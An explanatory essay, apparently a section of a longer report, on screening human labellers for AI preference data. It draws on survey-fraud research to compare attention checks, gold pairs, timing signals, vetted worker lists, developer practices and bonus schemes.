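*Beyond Bot Detection* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 anti-fraud checks on two surveys from autumn 2021. One was for Rust programmers, paid $10 and was advertised on open forums. The other paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.75 to judge social media profiles. The researchers identified bad responses by reading the written answers, without looking at the checks. By that standard, 239 of the 289 Rust responses and 116 of the 162 Mechanical Turk responses were bad.

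The table shows how many of the bad responses some of the checks flagged, and how many good ones they flagged by mistake.

| Check | Rust: bad flagged | Rust: good flagged | Mechanical Turk: bad flagged | Mechanical Turk: good flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions about Rust code | 98% | 22% | – | – |
| The second of those questions alone | 82% | 2% | – | – |
| Attention check | 78% | 42% | 75% | 39% |
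| Similar question asked twice | 44% | 8% | 28% | 11% |
| Signs of a hidden connection | 79% | 20% | 97% | 83% |
| Same browser as another response | 40% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Same IP address as another response | 14% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

The questions about Rust worked best. Of the responses that failed at least one of the three, 95.5% were bad, but that share is high partly because 83% of all responses to the survey were bad. On a labelling project with 1,000 people, 50 of them frauds, the same questions would flag 49 frauds and 209 honest people. The second question alone would be much more useful there, flagging 41 frauds and 19 honest people.

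A developer can test people who claim to be nurses or programmers in the same way, but the Rust survey took place before ChatGPT existed. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by an American research organisation, concludes that knowledge questions no longer work against bots that use language models. People can also paste the questions into a chatbot. Asking the questions on a video call would still work, and is practical for a developer who is hiring 50 doctors.

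The check for hidden connections did badly on Mechanical Turk, where it flagged most of the good responses. Zhang and colleagues call a combination of five checks quite effective. It caught every bad response there, but it also flagged 41 of the 46 good ones. About 74% of the responses it flagged were bad, compared with 72% of all responses. However, some of the "good" respondents had hidden their location or taken the survey from several accounts, so a buyer might not have wanted their answers.

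Recognising a browser from details such as its version and the screen size carries over better. On Mechanical Turk, this method identified 14 people who apparently controlled an average of 3.4 accounts each. Duplicate accounts can do extra harm in labelling, because one person could cast all three votes on a pair and make the verdict look unanimous. A supplier can prevent this by never sending the same pair to two accounts that share a device, which doesn't require accusing anyone or penalising honest people who share a computer.

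Shared IP addresses are weaker evidence of fraud, because many people can share one, especially on mobile networks. In Northeastern University's *An interview with Jason Radford* (2026), the sociologist, who runs a large online research panel, describes a survey completed 100 times from one address, with few of the responses failing quality checks. Radford also found reCAPTCHA too weak to use in deciding which data to keep.

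Checking identity documents when an account opens doesn't stop its owner from renting it out later. Repeated video or face checks would catch some of this, but they cost money and intrude on privacy.

NORC recommends panels recruited at random instead, though it runs such a panel itself. These panels would be too expensive for most labelling, but a developer could use a small one as a benchmark, as Pew did for polls. If contractors prefer the longer answer 55% of the time and 500 randomly recruited people prefer it 40% of the time on similar pairs, the 15-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about four points. The developer would know that the contractors' labels are skewed towards longer answers without working out who was responsible. Some of the gap could reflect honest disagreement, since contractors follow written guidelines and may differ from the public.

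### Attention checks and gold pairs

An attention check is useful only if inattentive people fail it. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) describes a 2024 questionnaire about mobile phones with five checks mixed in. Nearly everyone passed the two sums, such as 17 − 12, probably because a sum stands out among sentences. The other three checks were statements, such as one saying that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers got all five right.

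The researchers also asked everything twice in different words to measure how closely each person's two sets of answers matched. Among workers recruited without restrictions, the average correlation was 0.11. Removing everyone who failed a sum or one of the two easier statements raised it only to 0.16. The strictest rule, which removed over 80% of these workers, still left the correlation below 0.5.

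Good respondents can also fail checks. The check in the Rust survey was a question about which industry respondents worked in, followed by an instruction to ignore the question and choose the option in italics. Of the 21 good respondents who failed, 16 chose "Information Technology", which was probably the industry they worked in.

Gold pairs avoid both problems if they look like the rest of the work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend pairs that have the same format as ordinary ones but in which one answer is almost indisputably better. They used a reward model to select such pairs and tested them on Prolific. The gold pairs revealed labellers' behaviour better than survey-style checks that tell people which option to choose.

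Gold pairs are much more powerful than attention checks because each person labels so many pairs. Suppose a careful labeller passes 97% of gold pairs, and another is just as careful on most pairs but clicks at random on 20% of them. The second will pass about 88%. With ten gold pairs, a rule that flags anyone who fails two or more would catch this person only 36% of the time. With 100 gold pairs, flagging anyone who fails seven or more would catch them 97% of the time. Both rules wrongly flag about 3% of careful labellers. An ordinary survey has no room for 100 attention checks, but in a batch of 2,000 labels, 100 gold pairs add only 5% to the cost.

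The choice of gold pairs matters as well as the number. If the better answer is the longer one in every gold pair, a labeller who always chooses the longer answer gets a perfect score. A developer can solve this by making the better answer the shorter one in half of the pairs. The developer should also spread the pairs through the whole project, because NORC cites reports of fraudsters who begin surveys by hand to get past the first checks and then switch to software.

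Labellers who consult a chatbot will pass most gold pairs. Survey researchers have tried questions that real people usually get wrong and software gets right. The labelling equivalent would be pairs on which people and chatbots usually disagree. One match with the chatbot's choice doesn't prove cheating, since some people honestly prefer it, but a labeller who agrees with a chatbot on 45 of 50 such pairs is worth investigating. This would work only until cheats learned to expect such pairs.

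### Explanations, keystrokes and timing

Developers can ask labellers to explain their choices, which gives them text to inspect. But in Wu's experiment, people's explanations for choices they had not made were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would have revealed a wrong label. Explanations also slow down every comparison, and a chatbot can write them. Developers could limit the delay by asking for explanations on only a small random sample of pairs, and could still catch people who paste in chatbot text by recording how they type.

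A record that someone left the page was weak evidence of AI use in the drone survey, and it is weak evidence of other cheating too. In a study of CloudResearch's vetted workers, researchers asked them not to look up the answers to a set of factual questions, though the workers had made no promise about it. During those questions 18% left the survey, but only 3% admitted to looking up answers. Some of those who left were probably reading a message instead. Leaving the page is even weaker evidence of cheating if the developer lets labellers use search engines or chatbots, as some do.

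Response times are easy to record. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) reports that survey researchers often treat less than one second per question as too fast. Labelling needs a higher minimum time. Two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both in full. Such a quick choice may still be reasonable if one answer is a refusal or opens with an obvious mistake.

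A better test is whether a person slows down when the work gets harder. In the Rust survey, good respondents spent longer on the difficult technical section, while bad respondents' times depended less on difficulty. With thousands of labels per person, a developer could measure how much longer each labeller spends on longer answers. Someone who knows about the test can wait before clicking, but waiting removes much of the profit from rushing.

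### Lists of vetted workers

A company can keep a list of people who have done well before instead of checking everyone in each new study. By 2022 CloudResearch had sorted Mechanical Turk workers into an Approved Group of about 100,000 and a Blocked Group of about 65,000. It used its own test questions, technical signs such as suspicious locations, and researchers' reports of workers they didn't want back.

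Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, gave the same survey to about 300 people from each group and another 300 from an open sample. The open sample had the usual entry requirements of a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks.

| Measure | Approved | Open sample | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions right, out of six | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
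| Attention checks passed, out of four | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay over $20 for a soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |
| Effect in the trolley experiment | 62 points | 43 points | 21 points |

The last row shows the gap between answers to the two versions of the trolley question. By the square rule for weakened effects, a researcher using the open sample would need about twice as many people as one using the Approved Group.

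Five of the six authors work for CloudResearch, which sells access to the Approved Group. Hauser, the lead author, does not, and the team published its data. Some of the result follows from how the company sorted the workers, because it had already used similar questions to do so. The trolley result is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone passing a check.

Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to the platforms, also found that vetting saves money. They calculated that each respondent who gave good data cost $1.90 on Prolific and $2.00 through CloudResearch, but $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. The prices per respondent imply that about two-thirds of the Prolific respondents gave good data, compared with a quarter on Mechanical Turk.

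Amazon designated some workers as "Masters" based on their past performance. In Shimoni and Axelrod's study, at least 90% of Masters passed all five checks, and the average correlation between their two sets of answers was about 0.7. Hiring a Master cost only an extra 5% of the worker's pay. Workers with a 95% approval rate did no better than workers recruited without restrictions.

Vetted lists should work even better for labels than for surveys, because a supplier can see all of a person's work over many months. Researchers rarely reject bad work, so CloudResearch lets them pay participants but exclude them from later studies, and it looks for people whom several researchers have excluded. A label supplier could collect the same reports from developers without asking them to prove fraud. It would need to keep testing people on the list, because an account with a good record is worth more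 to someone who wants to rent it.

### How AI developers have chosen labellers

AI developers have published little about how they screen labellers, and the best-known accounts are now dated. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better, aiming for about 75% agreement. It also hired a second group without the test. Contractors in the tested group agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% in the untested group, so the test had no obvious benefit for consistency.

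For HH-RLHF in 2022, Anthropic used workers including Mechanical Turk Masters. It checked samples of their writing but did not select workers based on how well their labels agreed.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a more recent account from a developer, labellers had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots for other tasks, but they couldn't rely on one entirely and had to make the final decision themselves. Under such rules, using a chatbot isn't contamination as long as the labeller still makes the choice.

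The developer also tested how much its instructions helped. It started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added labels collected in three different ways:

| What labellers received | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search and chatbots | 74.2 |

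The first gain, 0.4 points, is too small to trust, because differences between the three sets of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points. The full procedure clearly helped, but part of its benefit may come from benchmarks that reward factual accuracy, which search engines improve. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions of taste, where a chatbot's suggestion could pull labels towards the chatbot's own preferences.

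Developers can't easily judge a labeller's effort by the finished model's performance. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that this performance is known only late and reflects everyone's labels together.

Outsiders can't check the labellers, whereas survey companies have had to answer their critics. Douglas and colleagues describe a study by researchers affiliated with Prolific that ranked Prolific's data above CloudResearch's. CloudResearch's team noticed that the researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the researchers then published a second study with the filters on. If a developer made the same mistake in a private comparison of two label suppliers, probably nobody outside the company would notice.

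### Careful people with unusual views

Selecting labellers for agreement, as OpenAI did, can remove honest people who hold minority views. Suppose that 80 of 100 careful labellers choose the gentler of two replies 80% of the time, and the other 20 choose it 40% of the time. Overall, the gentler reply wins 72% of the votes. The developer then tests everyone on 20 such pairs and keeps those who choose the gentler reply at least 15 times. About four-fifths of the larger group pass, but almost nobody in the smaller group does. Among those who remain, the gentler reply wins 80% of the votes.

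The same change would occur if 29% of the labels came from people who always chose the gentler reply. The developer would probably see it as an improvement, because two labellers would agree 68% of the time instead of 60%.

The usual answer to this objection is to test effort instead of opinion. A gold pair in which one reply contains a plain factual error doesn't penalise anyone for disliking gentle replies, so both groups should pass. Another test is to show people the same pair twice and compare each person's second choice only with their first. The repeated pairs should be ones on which the labeller reported a strong preference, since a careful person who finds two replies equally good may well switch.

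This answer is convincing for differences in taste but less so for differences in language or circumstances. A careful person who reads English slowly may miss an error in a gold pair or take suspiciously long over it. NORC warns that strict screening can remove people with poor internet connections, little digital experience or lapses of attention. It also cites a 2023 study that found AI-text detectors are biased against non-native English writers. If a chatbot will serve such people, a reward model trained without their labels will be worse at predicting what they want.

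Vetted lists can change a sample too. The Masters workers in Shimoni and Axelrod's study were about 45 years old on average, compared with 33 for workers recruited without restrictions. CloudResearch's Approved Group was 10.3% Hispanic, compared with 15.2% of Mechanical Turk workers as a whole. Hauser and colleagues see no large loss of representativeness. Some of the difference may come from removing bogus respondents, who Pew found often claim to be Hispanic. A developer can't tell from the percentages alone how many real people a list has excluded. To find out, it would have to run the checks on people it had already confirmed were careful and were who they said they were, and compare failure rates between groups.

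Radford limits the harm by deciding separately whether to pay someone and whether to use their answers. People from disadvantaged backgrounds are more likely to make mistakes that look suspicious, so he gives participants the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether to pay them. His team then scores each response and runs the analysis with and without the low scorers. A developer could similarly train one reward model with the suspicious labels and one without them, then ask trusted people to judge the pairs on which the models disagree. That would show whether the suspicious labels were careless or expressed a preference missing from the other labels.

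### Paying for careful work

Higher pay might reduce the need for checks, but the evidence is mixed. Douglas and colleagues cite a study in which better-paid Mechanical Turk workers gave better data. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) cites four more studies as evidence that pay improves effort and quality. However, one of them, by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but didn't improve its quality. Pay doesn't fully explain bad data, since all three groups in the CloudResearch study earned the same $1.25 for about 12 minutes and gave very different answers.

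Santy and colleagues argue that relying on money alone can backfire, because it replaces people's interest in the task. Their main example is a 1973 experiment with young children who liked drawing. Those who were promised a reward drew less in their free time after the reward ended, and their pictures were slightly worse. It is doubtful how far this applies to contractors, few of whom would compare chatbot answers for fun. The experiment is a better argument against paying the volunteers who vote on Arena.

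A bonus for passing gold pairs gives labellers a direct reason to be careful. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract with a base payment and a bonus for those who pass. Because they assume that labellers choose how much effort to make in response to the test, extra gold pairs help more slowly than in ordinary statistics. With n gold pairs, the developer's loss from being unable to observe labellers' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 pairs to 400 cuts it by a little over half.

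The better the test separates careful labellers from careless ones, the smaller the bonus can be. Suppose a careful labeller spends three minutes on each of 2,000 pairs. Clicking at random on 20% of them saves 20 hours, worth $300 to someone who values their time at $15 an hour. With the ten-pair test, being careful raises the chance of a bonus by only 32 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed $929 to make care worthwhile. With the 100-pair test, being careful raises the chance by 94 points, so a bonus of about $320 is enough. At $1 per label, the extra 90 gold pairs cost $90.

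The greater danger is that a bonus rewards passing the test, even when the answers come from a chatbot. A labeller who pastes every pair into a chatbot saves even more time than one who clicks at random, and will usually pass the gold pairs. Raising the bonus then makes chatbot use more attractive. A developer could base part of the bonus on the peer-prediction score that discounts agreement with a chatbot, or pay by the hour so that finishing early earns nothing extra.
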